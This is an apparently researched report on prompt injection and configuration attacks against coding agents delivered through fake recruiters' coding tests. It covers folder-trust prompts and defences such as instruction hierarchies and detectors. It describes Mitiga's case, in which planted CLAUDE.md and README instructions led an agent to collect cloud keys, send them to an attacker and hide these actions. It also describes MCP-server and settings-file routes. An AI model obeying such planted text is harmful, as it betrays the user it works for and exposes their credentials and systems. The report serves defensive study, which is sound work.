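Fable 5.1's rate in coding is 0.3 percent, 9 percent or 57 percent, depending on the attacker and how the rate is calculated. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but did much worse against the stronger one. A low score may therefore mean only that the test used a weak attacker. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, but that result does not prove the model is immune.

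The results for Fable 5.1 mostly come from an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers in its place when a filter detects possible misuse for hacking. Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the valid requests in the first adaptive test and about 64 percent in the second, and every successful attack was on a request it answered. No attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which numbered 369 in the first test and 2,826 in the second. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. Customers get the same combination of models, so those who choose Fable 5.1 may still depend on how well Opus 4.8 resists attacks.

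Anthropic considers the stronger attacker more powerful than real ones are likely to be. That attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a fake recruiter usually doesn't know which agent a candidate uses and risks discovery with every failure. The 57 percent figure is therefore best read as a stress-test result. The fixed benchmark, however, probably understates the risk, because a determined attacker would not be limited to old attacks.

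Both companies have since replaced the tested models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, and OpenAI's newer model is GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures above may not hold for either successor.

The vendors' measurements also don't replace the results of Zhu and colleagues. The vendors measure whether a model obeys text it should ignore, but a model that never did so could still execute a poisoned test file when its user asked it to run the tests. A good average on a benchmark doesn't rule out a high rate for a particular attack. In Forever Security's result, Codex followed one real attacker's file in more than 90 percent of attempts.

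### How a small chance adds up

A developer's risk grows with the number of strangers' projects they open. If each project has an independent chance p of a successful attack, the chance of at least one successful attack in n projects is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose one in 50 of the projects a freelancer receives is poisoned, and the freelancer's agent follows the planted instruction in 10 percent of those. Then p, the chance that any given project leads to a successful attack, is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percent. The chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18 percent, over 100 projects and about 63 percent over 500. Nobody knows the true share of poisoned projects, so these figures only illustrate how the risk grows with the number of projects.

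The formula assumes that each project is an independent attempt, but test results show that this is wrong for repeated attacks on a model. Some situations are easy to exploit, while others stay hard however often the attacker tries. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that older model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would succeed at least once in about 99 percent of cases, but the measured figure was 63 percent. Fable 5.1's results against the first adaptive attacker show the same pattern. With a success rate of 9.26 percent and independent attempts, a scenario would have less than one chance in 100 million of surviving 200 attempts, yet nine of the 40 scenarios did.

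In the extreme case, the 10 percent means that the agent always follows one kind of planted text in ten and never follows the other nine. If all the poisoned projects also come from one campaign that uses a single kind, either every attack on the freelancer fails or the first one succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is then about 9 percent over 100 projects instead of 18, and 10 percent over 500 instead of 63. Opening 100 projects safely would also be weak evidence about the next campaign, which may use a different kind of text.

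This dependence doesn't lower the expected number of victims. If a campaign reaches 1,000 developers and the attack succeeds against an average of 1 percent of their agents, the expected number is ten, whether or not the cases are independent. But when many people use the same agent with the same settings, a text that works on one of them will probably work on many others, so most campaigns may have almost no victims and an occasional one may have a great many.

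## What is known of recruitment attacks that target coding agents

*The Take-Home Test* (2026), a report by the security company Mitiga, is the clearest published account of a fake recruiter using prompt injection. It describes a coding test written for the candidate's agent, but it is uncertain whether the attack was real or staged. There is better evidence for attacks that combined fake recruiters with AI tools in other ways, and for North Korean malware that a coding agent helped to install. Investigators did not report that planted instructions took control of an agent in those attacks.

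An attack counts here as observed if an investigator found it used against a real target, demonstrated if researchers made it work on their own machines, and inferred if someone argues that attackers could combine known techniques but nobody has shown them doing so. Parts of one case can have different grades, as when researchers demonstrate a flaw but only suppose that a recruiter would exploit it.

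### Mitiga's coding test

According to Mitiga, the candidate received a private invitation to a repository on a well-known hosting site. The repository looked like an ordinary web application, with documentation and contribution guidelines. It contained no malware, but it had instructions for coding agents in CLAUDE.md, in Cursor's rules file and in a part of the README that people don't normally see.

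The developer opened the project in Cursor and only asked how to run it locally, but the agent started running commands. Within 29 seconds it had opened the file that held the developer's keys for Amazon's cloud service. It then identified the account, looked up which server clusters the developer could reach, searched the project for more secrets and sent the results to the attacker. All this took 1 minute 51 seconds. The planted text included an instruction not to mention these actions. Security software raised no alert, because developers run the same commands every day.

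The attack depended on broad permissions. The developer had given the agent a terminal and MCP tools, and had turned on a mode that let it run commands without asking. With that mode off, the developer would have seen a request to open a credentials file, which looks much stranger than a request to run a setup script. The machine also held a long-lived key for an automated build account, and cleaning the machine would not have cancelled the key.

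One of the repository's files was project configuration that connected the agent to an MCP server run by the attacker, but Mitiga says that the repository held only hidden instructions. The server's tool description listed the credentials as a input, so it was also text meant to steer the model. The theft still depended on the model's decision to collect the credentials and call the tool, so this is prompt injection, although the configuration provided the channel for sending them to the attacker.

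Mitiga writes about the case as a real event. It mentions a victim, calls the case "this specific incident", gives the time of each command to the second and declines to attribute the attack to any known group. But it does not date the attack, identify the victim, the repository or the model, or explain how it got the log. Its summary describes lasting access to the victim's production systems, while the later, more detailed section only lists what an attacker could do with such a key. Hyrax's *Agent instruction files are code. Review them like code* (2026) describes the attack as something Mitiga "demonstrated", though that may be loose wording in a second-hand account.

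The missing details prevent anyone else from checking Mitiga's account, but they don't show that Mitiga staged the attack, since a company protecting a client would leave out many of the same ones. Mitiga also has a commercial interest, because it sells cloud security and offers a free scanner for such files. The attack is best described as reported as observed, but unconfirmed. Even if it was an exercise, it showed that the attack can work with those permissions, though a single run isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

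### Fake recruiters and altered agent settings

In November 2026, Google's threat researchers publicly attributed attacks on cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe to a suspected North Korean group they call MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the group used fake recruiter profiles on job sites to send people to a fake meeting page. The page told them to run a "diagnostic" script to fix a problem with the meeting.

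The attackers then moved into the companies' internal repositories and changed the Claude Code settings so that the tool downloaded a backdoor whenever it started. Anyone who checked out one of those repositories and opened Claude Code in it installed the backdoor. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) describes the same sequence and says that Google saw it in multiple intrusions.

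These attacks used both a recruitment lure and a coding agent, but at different stages and usually against different people. The recruiter deceived one employee without sending a repository, and the altered settings then infected colleagues' computers. The attacks did not require a model to process any text, so they were not prompt injection. Attackers could put the same settings in a take-home test, but for this group that is an inference.

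### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that North Korea denies this. Binance published its own account on 3 November.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a Binance software engineer through a real job-hunting platform. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes Binance's statement that the engineer was told to download an "assignment" containing "a malicious code repository" onto a work computer. The code ran during setup and replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version. Binance's account, as the press reports it, does not suggest that the engineer used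 an agent to open the project.

A month later, on 20 October, the attackers used the engineer's computer to reach an internal Binance AI tool, and used that tool to take over two colleagues' computers. One of those computers held a token for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used credentials stolen from that computer to run a malicious script against the system that authorises payments from Binance's wallets.

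The press accounts do not explain what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it. The attackers may have planted text for it to read, typed requests under the engineer's account, or used connections the tool already had. None of the accounts mentions prompt injection. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests, but does not prove, that the tool had too much access.

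According to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026), another engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool in June, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. The article's headline attributes the hack to "vibe coding" (having AI write software), but no coding agent did anything harmful in this step. The engineer's interest in AI coding gave the attackers an opening.

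### PromptMink

A North Korean campaign called PromptMink got malware into a project through a commit that an AI model had helped to write. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, a report for the security company ReversingLabs, Pezo (2026) attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima. Over seven months, the company found more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly on npm. Some were bait packages that offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects. These contained no malicious code but depended on other packages that stole secrets. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers released the same code under a new name that day and made the bait packages depend on it, so the bait could keep its reputation.

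In each package's README, the attackers boasted about how well it did its job. Pezo suggests that they wrote these texts for coding agents looking for a package that exactly fits their task, and cites two cases. In January 2026, a bot called Zora posted on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, that it had used one of the bait packages to create a cryptocurrency because the package had a function it needed. On 28 February, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus added the same package to an automated trading program, apparently written for a programming contest. The malicious package came with it and could expose the wallets of the program's users.

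The packages and the commit were observed, but the attackers' intention is an inference. Pezo says at one point that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people, but later says only that agents "might have been" the real targets. Two cases can't establish that agents were easier to deceive without figures for how many people chose the packages unaided. A co-author credit doesn't show that the agent chose the package, since the developer may have asked for it by name.

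If the READMEs did influence Claude, they probably did so through persuasion rather than prompt injection. An agent building a trading program must choose packages, and reading their descriptions is a sensible way to do it. A false description misleads the agent about a product, as a false advertisement misleads a buyer, but doesn't tell the agent to do something outside its task. Pezo calls the technique "knowledge injection" and compares it to search-engine-style optimisation for language models. The error message in 0DIN's demonstration, by contrast, named a command for the agent to run.

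A model that ignored every instruction in a README could still treat the README's claims as true and install the package. Checking the package and its dependencies against a list of known malware could prevent the installation, whether a person or a model chose the package.

PromptMink also lacks a recruitment lure. ReversingLabs had earlier attributed to the same group a separate campaign that used fake interviews and coding tests to deliver malicious packages. The group therefore knows how to pose as a recruiter and may have written text to appeal to agents, but the published evidence doesn't show it doing both in one attack.

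### How strong the evidence is

Researchers who find a flaw in a coding agent often name fake interviews as a way to exploit it. Expert Insights' *Amazon Q Flaw Let Attackers Steal Cloud Credentials* describes how the security company Wiz demonstrated that one planted configuration file could give an attacker the cloud access of a developer who opened the folder. Wiz listed fake coding tests as one possible way to deliver the file. This is a reasonable inference, since fake recruiters already send malicious repositories, but it is not evidence that any of them has used this flaw.

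The table grades the main cases, including some in which no recruiter took part.

| Case | Recruiter's part | What affected the agent or AI tool | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitiga's coding test | Sent the repository | Prompt injection, helped by configuration | Reported as observed, unconfirmed |
| Altered Claude Code settings | Gained the first access | Configuration | Observed |
| Binance | Sent a malicious repository | Misuse of an internal AI tool, method not public | Observed; injection not reported |
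| PromptMink | None | Probably persuasion by package descriptions | Packages observed; intention inferred |
| AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder | None known | Prompt injection | Observed; installation blocked |
| 0DIN's setup error | Suggested as a delivery route | Prompt injection | Demonstrated; recruiter inferred |
| Amazon Q flaw | Suggested as a delivery route | Configuration | Demonstrated; recruiter inferred |

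Investigators have observed recruiters sending poisoned repositories and, separately, planted instructions leading an agent to attempt an installation. Only Mitiga's case combines the two. The evidence is stronger for attacks on agents' settings files. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* describes a class of worms that target them, although it does not connect the worms with recruiters.

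### Whether agents raise or lower the risk

In June 2026, a coding agent helped a developer avoid a fake recruiter's trap. *A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer* (Imankulov, 2026) describes how a recruiter for a small cryptocurrency start-up asked Imankulov for help with outdated packages in a public GitHub project. Suspicious of the approach, Imankulov rented a throwaway server, cloned the project there and started an agent that could only read and search files.

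The agent almost immediately flagged a file disguised as a set of tests. Installing the project's packages would start the file, which would then run whatever a remote server sent back. Imankulov found using the agent more productive than reading the code himself, because the backdoor looked like a beginner's sloppy work. Checking the people involved would have been slower. The commits carried the name of a real developer, who told Imankulov that someone had impersonated him. The recruiter's profile belonged to a real arts journalist, yet the person using it argued confidently about software versions and pressed Imankulov to install the packages.

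This is one success by someone who was already suspicious, against code that apparently wasn't written to fool a model. In AI Now's Friendly Fire demonstration, the agents could run commands, and they ran the malicious program after judging it safe. A read-only agent can also misjudge the program, but it would give a wrong answer without infecting the machine. The throwaway server separately protected against project settings that run programs.

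A warning from such an agent is more useful than the absence of one. As an invented example, suppose a candidate thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a project is poisoned, and the agent flags 80 percent of poisoned projects and 5 percent of clean ones. The chance that the project is poisoned rises to 80 percent after a warning and falls to 5 percent without one. If attackers learn to deceive the agent and it flags only 30 percent of poisoned projects, the chance after a clean result is about 16 percent, so the inspection hardly reassures the candidate. No published study measures how well agents detect real recruiters' projects.

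Agents can also increase the risk. Pezo points out that attackers can test their text on a coding agent before publishing it, which they can't do in the same way with the particular person they plan to deceive. Binance's case shows that a company's AI tool can help an intruder reach other employees, even if the tool played no part in the original infection.

Whether an agent raises the risk depends partly on what the developer would have done without it. The project sent to Imankulov would have infected anyone who installed its packages by hand, so an agent that installed them would have added little danger, and one that inspected the code first could have prevented the infection. If Mitiga's description is accurate, its repository was harmless to anyone who ran the application without an agent. An agent can therefore protect a developer against ordinary malware while exposing them to text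 written for models. Whether it makes them safer overall depends on which attack is more common and on what the agent is allowed to do.

### Why attackers may not need prompt injection

Ordinary malicious code still works and can reach many people. TechSpot puts the number of devices infected through fake coding tests at 30,000. At Binance, a repository that ran code during setup was enough to start the final stage of a $6.3 billion theft. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that every step except the use of the internal AI tool followed classic methods and that "none of it required a model" (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

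A fake recruiter also has practical reasons to prefer ordinary malicious code over prompt injection. The code runs whether the candidate or an agent types the install command, and it does the same thing each time. Planted instructions work only if the candidate uses an agent, the model follows them and the agent has permission to act. A failed attempt may produce a warning that exposes the recruiter. These reasons suggest that injection will remain less common, but nobody has published evidence of how attackers choose between the two methods.

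Attackers' reasons for using malware instead of instructions aimed at an agent could weaken. Microsoft has already made VS Code's automatic tasks harder to abuse, and scanners are better at finding malicious code than ordinary-looking prose. Attackers can also put both malware and instructions for an agent in the same repository. The group that altered Claude Code's settings has shown that it follows changes in developers' tools.

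The small number of known cases is also weaker evidence that these attacks are rare than it would be for malware. An injection may leave only a record of normal-looking commands, with no malicious program for investigators to find and compare with other attacks. Victims who were interviewing in secret may also not report the attack. Investigators could search public repositories for planted instructions, as Trend Micro did for malicious code, but they would miss a coding test shared by private invitation, as Mitiga's was.

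## What it means to trust a project folder

Many attacks that use project settings work only after the developer has told an editor or agent to trust the folder. Vendors usually regard what happens next as something the user agreed to. Researchers who report these attacks often reply that users don't know how much they are agreeing to.

Folder trust is a stored permission that lets a program act on project files it would otherwise ignore. The program attaches the permission to the folder's location on the user's computer, without first checking whether the files are safe. Command approval separately determines which commands the agent may run later.

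### What changes when the user accepts

VS Code now opens a new folder in Restricted Mode without first asking about trust, and a banner lets the user grant trust later, according to its current documentation, *Workspace Trust*. GitHub (2026) announced this change with the releases of June and early July. In Restricted Mode, the user can read and edit files, but the editor disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, some project settings and many extensions. Granting trust lifts these limits for the folder and all its subfolders. A user can also trust a parent folder, and every project inside it then starts out trusted.

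According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder when they start an interactive session in one they haven't already trusted, and it saves the answer for that directory. In the home directory, acceptance lasts only for the session. Project rules that forbid an action, or require Claude Code to ask first, apply even before the user accepts. Rules that allow actions without asking take effect only after the user accepts, as do access to additional folders and most environment settings. Claude Code always ignores some settings in a project's files, including the one that starts a session in auto mode.

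A project's MCP servers have their own approval prompt, but the project's settings can also contain an approval for them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores this approval in an untrusted folder, which implies that the approval takes effect once the user has accepted the folder.

*Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex asks whether the user trusts the folder's contents, with "no" as the default. If the user declines, Codex skips the project's configuration, hooks, rules, skills and MCP servers. The user's own settings still load, as OpenAI's *Config basics* explains. If the user accepts, Codex also loads the project's settings, but hooks need a separate review.

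### Author, folder, present contents, future contents

VS Code's dialog is about whether the user trusts the authors, Claude Code's is about the project, and Codex's is about the contents. All three products then store the user's answer as a property of the folder.

Trusting a folder means treating a location as safe, whatever files arrive there. Codex did this with the Downloads folder in Forever Security's tests, although any website could save a file in it. Trusting whoever wrote the files is a judgement about a person, and the files can be dangerous even when that judgement is correct, because an honest developer's computer may be infected.

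Trust in the present contents is a judgement about the files as they are now, and it is the only one of the four that reading the files could justify. Trust in the future contents is a prediction about everyone who will be able to change the project, including how well they protect their accounts. Someone who has carefully read a stranger's code may have good reason to trust today's version without having any reason to trust next month's. The stored permission applies to a location, so it normally extends to future contents even when the prompt was about something else.

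### Whether the prompt tells users what will happen

Vendors' replies to two security companies, Adversa and Mindgard, amount to an argument with three premises: users can see from the trust prompt what they are permitting, they can judge whether to trust the project, and their acceptance covers what the project's files do afterwards. If all three are true, a program that starts after acceptance has the user's permission, so running it is not a vulnerability.

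Adversa objects to the first premise. *TrustFall* (Utevsky, May 2026) describes a test project that contained an MCP server and a setting that approved it. When the researcher opened the project in Claude Code 2.1.129 and pressed Enter at the trust prompt, the server started before the model did anything. Check Point had said that Anthropic's 2025 fix made servers wait for the user's approval, but in this test the server needed no approval beyond the user accepting the folder.

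Older versions of the prompt warned that a project's server file could run code, and let the user trust the folder but keep its servers switched off. Version 2.1 replaced this with the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a note that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Utevsky objects that "here" is misleading, because an MCP server has all the user's privileges and can read keys and source code anywhere on the machine.

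Utevsky found that the command-line versions of three other agents also started a project's servers once the user trusted the folder. The prompts differed in how much they disclosed, but all four defaulted to "yes".

| Agent, May 2026 | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt lists them by name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

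Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, holding that a user who accepts the trust prompt consents to the project's entire configuration. Utevsky doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to define its threat model this way, but questions whether users give informed consent. Users can tell from the word "execute" that code may run, but not that a program chosen by the project's author may start immediately and access files outside the folder.

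Utevsky's best evidence is a comparison of two settings in Claude Code. When a project tried to turn off permission checks for the agent's tools, the user got a second warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default. When a project approved its own servers, no such warning appeared, although a server can do harm without the model deciding anything. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them. That may explain why the designs differ, but it doesn't answer the question about consent. The red warning also suggests that Anthropic once thought the general prompt was not enough for at least one dangerous setting.

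Anthropic has since changed both prompts. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.218 Major Updates* (2026) reports that the trust prompt now shows the repository root that the permission covers. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.257, a project cannot turn off the permission checks at all. Neither change shows the user which servers will start.

It is unclear how much a fuller prompt would help. Gemini CLI lists servers by name, but the project's author chooses the names. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, compares the trust prompt to a browser warning that almost everyone accepts, and Utevsky writes that developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week, though neither gives data. If they are right, users who ignore a short prompt may well ignore a longer one.

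In automated runs, nobody sees a trust prompt. Utevsky showed this in a test repository on GitHub, where the project's server sent out a planted secret seconds after the job started. Whoever set up the automation decided to trust it, but probably didn't make that decision about each change from a stranger that it would later process.

### Whether the user can judge the project

When the Visual Studio Code team introduced its trust prompt in *Workspace Trust* (2021), it wrote that the editor can't tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the user knows the source. It gave examples: your own code is fine, your company's is probably fine, a friend's depends, and code from "some random person on the internet" is definitely not fine.

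Datadog Security Labs argues that a user can't be sure a project is safe, because an attacker needs only one hiding place and a reviewer would have to check every hook, skill, MCP server, editor task, container setting, environment variable, start-up file and ordinary program. Datadog publishes a search for the common hiding places but warns that an empty result doesn't show that a project is safe, because a setting can refer to a file the search doesn't cover.

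A vendor could fairly answer that the prompt only requires users to judge the source of the code, not review the code itself. Most people can do that when the project is their own or their employer's. The VS Code documentation suggests for the same reason that repositories from well-known organisations are usually safe to trust.

Fake recruiters make an untrustworthy source look sound, and a repository from a trustworthy source can still be infected, as DataStax's was. The premise that users can judge what to trust therefore holds for much everyday work but fails for a coding test from someone the developer has never met. Vendors are right that their software has even less information about the source than the user does. That is a reason to give an unfamiliar project fewer permissions, but it doesn't make the user's answer reliable.

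### Whether one acceptance covers later changes

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* tests the third premise. Mindgard found that if someone changed a harmless project's configuration after a user had trusted it, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI would load the new version without asking again. The user only had to fetch the latest changes and reopen the agent. Mindgard also found nine other ways to exploit this gap in Claude Code, some of which ran commands. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the program checks something once and relies on the result after the thing has changed. The researcher Billieres separately reported that Claude Code had tied its approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so a different command under the same name needed no new approval.

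Mindgard reported its findings in February 2026, and all three vendors closed the reports without treating them as vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that trusting a workspace includes trusting its ongoing contents, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review. OpenAI said that the user had already trusted the repository, that repeated prompts could cause approval fatigue, and that developers could face overlapping questions if every tool asked about the same change. Google said the behaviour was intended.

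Anthropic's answer works best for a team that reviews every change. Mindgard replies that a reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a settings file among forty other files, and may not know that the word determines which program starts. A developer who cloned someone else's project usually has no part in its reviews. Mindgard also points out that the group of people who can change a project grows after the user has accepted it, which the prompts don't mention. A contractor who joins in July benefits from trust that the user granted in January, and so does anyone who steals a contributor's password.

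OpenAI's point about fatigue is harder to settle. Mindgard argues that hooks and server settings rarely change, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. This is plausible, but Mindgard gives no measurements, and neither does OpenAI's reply, as Mindgard reports it.

Other products already ask for approval again after a change. In August 2025, Check Point reported that the editor Cursor tied approval to a server's name, much as Billieres later found in Claude Code. Cursor's maker treated this as a vulnerability and released a fix within 13 days. VS Code asks users to confirm their trust when a server's configuration changes, and OpenAI's Codex does the same for hook definitions. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists settings that Codex now ignores in project files, including the notification and model-provider settings that Mindgard had named. The list doesn't include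 two other settings Mindgard named, which control the sandbox and command approval.

### Whether later execution is a vulnerability

Vendors do accept reports about code that runs without the user's acceptance. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* describes one such flaw, found by Check Point, in which Claude Code started MCP servers before the user had agreed to trust the folder. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes another, in which a malicious repository could pass as part of a folder the user already trusted, so its hooks ran without a prompt. Anthropic fixed both, and has consistently held that running code breaks the boundary only if it happens before the user accepts.

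A company can apply its trust boundary consistently and still have put it in the wrong place. Cursor's maker classed a stale approval as a vulnerability while Anthropic classed a similar one as intended behaviour, so the difference lies in what each company promises its users. The label affects users because a vulnerability normally gets a public record and a numbered release that fixes it, while they have to discover and guard against intended behaviour themselves.

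The developer and the vendor can also share responsibility. A developer who trusts a stranger's project on a work computer has taken a risk that the prompt mentions, if only vaguely. The vendor decides how much that one answer permits, which answer the Enter key selects and whether the answer ever expires. Mindgard goes further and argues that it is backwards to hold users responsible for auditing every change, since trust prompts exist because people can't do that. This is persuasive for changes to an old project, but less so for a new one, where the user at least had a chance to stop and think.

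### Four hard cases

A developer may have trusted a project months before a contributor changes it. The vendors treat that earlier decision as consent to the change, even though the developer could not have considered it and the contributor may have joined the project since. If consent requires some idea of what one is agreeing to, the earlier decision covers routine changes to a familiar project but not a new program that starts by itself.

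A colleague's infected repository poses a different problem, because the developer is right to trust the colleague. If the developer is opening the project for the first time, they accept the malicious settings with the rest of it, and a later comparison with that version would find nothing wrong. If they had already trusted a clean version, a new prompt could expose the change. Mindgard suggests that the prompt also name the person who made the change. But the attackers Trend Micro studied had disguised their additions as the victim's own work, so the name might falsely reassure the developer.

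A candidate with a coding test has little choice about trusting the project folder. They can read and edit the code in Restricted Mode, but they can't use the terminal, the debugger or an agent, and a candidate who has to repair a checkout page will need to run it. They may grant trust because the test requires it, without forming any view of the recruiter. By the VS Code team's examples from 2021, the candidate should not trust the folder, which means giving up the application or doing the test on a machine with nothing to steal. Granting trust is still a decision, but it is poor evidence that the candidate judged the project safe.

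A README may influence an agent without any new trust prompt. If someone clones a stranger's project into a trusted folder in VS Code, the project inherits that folder's trust, and an agent working there can read its README immediately. Pasting the README's text into a chat window doesn't trigger a folder trust prompt either. Even when a prompt does appear, a user who accepts it may be willing to let the project's build tools run but not want its author to direct the agent. Restricted Mode protects against this while it is on, because it disables agents.

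### Restricted mode by default

VS Code's new default lets people read a project's code, which is often all they want to do, without deciding whether to trust it. Pressing Enter out of habit no longer grants trust. Zed's *Worktree Trust* describes a similar default in that code editor, which doesn't start a project's MCP servers or language tools until the user trusts the project. Tools the user installed globally still run. Snowflake says the agent in its CoCo Desktop can't read files or load AGENTS.md in an untrusted folder, although adding a folder to the app's Agent Manager grants trust automatically.

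This protection adds a step for every new project and limits what the editor can do until the user grants trust. Users can avoid much of this inconvenience by keeping familiar projects in one trusted parent folder and unfamiliar ones elsewhere, as the VS Code documentation recommends, provided they never clone a stranger's project into the trusted folder. The protection ends when the user grants trust, so it gives a candidate time to inspect the test but doesn't make the test safer to run.

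### Separate consent for each power

Utevsky proposes that trusting a folder should not by itself allow a project to start programs. No file inside the project could approve the project's servers, and the user would approve each new server in a separate prompt, with refusal as the default. A candidate could then let an agent edit the web shop and still refuse an unexplained helper program.

Teams would lose some convenience, because a new member could no longer clone a project and have all its tools start immediately. Each person would have to approve the tools or opt in through their own settings. Users would also see more prompts, and would need to know what a hook or an MCP server is to answer them sensibly. Datadog's bypass of the hook review in Codex also suggests that separate prompts can cover only the capabilities a product's developers have thought of.

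Users of Claude Code can adopt part of this proposal now. Utevsky explains that a settings file meant for administrators can turn off automatic server approval, and that a cloned project cannot override it. Any developer can create this file on their own machine, but they have to know the problem exists.

### Trust tied to exact contents

Mindgard proposes that the agent compute a fingerprint of the relevant settings, and of any files they refer to, when the user grants trust. At each later start, the agent would check whether the fingerprint had changed. If it had, the agent would show the user what had changed and who had changed it, and wait for a new decision before running anything. According to Mindgard, Codex already computes a fingerprint of a project's configuration but doesn't use it to cancel old approvals.

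The number of extra prompts depends on which files trigger them. If a developer works in ten projects whose start-up settings each change every two months, one tool would show about five extra prompts a month, and three tools would show about 15. If the tools also checked instruction files, and those changed weekly in each project, a single tool would show more than 40 a month. Mindgard's argument that prompts would be rare is therefore strongest for hooks and servers. Checking all source code and tests would trigger a prompt after almost every update, and users would soon stop reading the prompts.

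A narrow fingerprint misses some attacks. Billieres notes that when a server's definition only names a package, an attacker can publish a malicious version of the package without changing the definition. Similarly, a script that downloads its instructions when it runs can behave differently without being edited. And a fingerprint can only reveal differences from the version the user first accepted, so it doesn't protect a candidate whose coding test was malicious from the start.

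## Keeping agents from obeying project content

After a developer has trusted a folder, the agent can still decline to follow instructions in the folder's files. Vendors support this by training models to give a README's instructions less weight than the user's, scanning text before the model reads it, and having a person or another model check commands before they run. Researchers have also designed agents in which the model that reads the README can't choose what the agent does.

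### Training models to rank instructions by source

The vendors' ranking of instructions goes back to a 2024 OpenAI paper, *The Instruction Hierarchy*. As Willison notes, the paper argues against having models refuse every instruction in untrusted text, because some are harmless and refusing them could make the product worse. It proposes that a model consider whether such an instruction supports or conflicts with the goals of higher-ranked sources.

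Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a formal version of OpenAI's rule. The sources rank in the order system, developer (whoever built the application), user, tool. Let B₀ be all the responses the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i. Going down the ranking, the model applies

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

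Each source can narrow the choice further, but the model ignores any source whose instructions conflict with those above it. Suppose a user asks an agent to install the web shop and report every change. A README instruction to keep one change quiet conflicts with that request, so the model ignores it. An instruction to run a setup script first doesn't conflict with anything, so the rule allows it even if it is malicious, because legitimate projects need to give setup instructions too.

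Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule by reinforcement learning. An attacking model generated lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones, and a small program scored whether GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked ones. When human testers adapted their attacks to the model, the share it resisted rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent after training, so about one attack in eight still worked. The model kept nearly all its ability in mathematics and science, though a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training attacks all involved an outright conflict that a program could score, so the model got little practice with harmful steps that look like part of the job.

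Models differ greatly in how well they keep to the ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, partly with a simulated coding agent whose task required it to read a README containing a planted instruction. When the planted text came from a tool, the models disregarded it in 69.6 percent of cases on average. Among the 12 models with detailed results, the rate ranged from 5.4 percent for an open Qwen model to 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. For a developer worried about theft, the average somewhat understates the models' resistance, because it includes requests to change the format or language of an answer, which the models ignored least often (49.8 percent). They ignored requests for unauthorised actions more often (77.7 percent).

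Telling models in the system prompt to distrust tool output helped some but not others. The average rose from 63.4 percent without a warning to 76.2 percent with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, while the Qwen model hardly changed.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that a model may miss an instruction, misjudge which one takes precedence, or reason correctly and then fail to act on its conclusion. The models in Friendly Fire that noticed a problem and carried on seem to have failed in the last way. A better understanding of which instructions take precedence wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

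### Detectors that scan project text

A detector is a model, usually small, that scores each piece of text for signs of an injection before the agent's main model receives it. The harness can then drop the text, stop and ask the user, or add a warning. Detectors are easy to add because neither the agent nor its model has to change.

Injection detectors' published scores are a poor guide to how they will perform in an agent. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on three benchmarks: BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, tables and code questions, and two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. With each detector set to raise false alarms on 1 percent of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95.1 percent of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1 percent of those in AgentDojo, and Prismor caught 72.2 percent in AgentDojo but only 15.2 percent in τ-bench.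 Where the training data was public, Liu traced the differences to how closely the test text resembled the detector's training examples. PIGuard had trained on complete BIPIA inputs.

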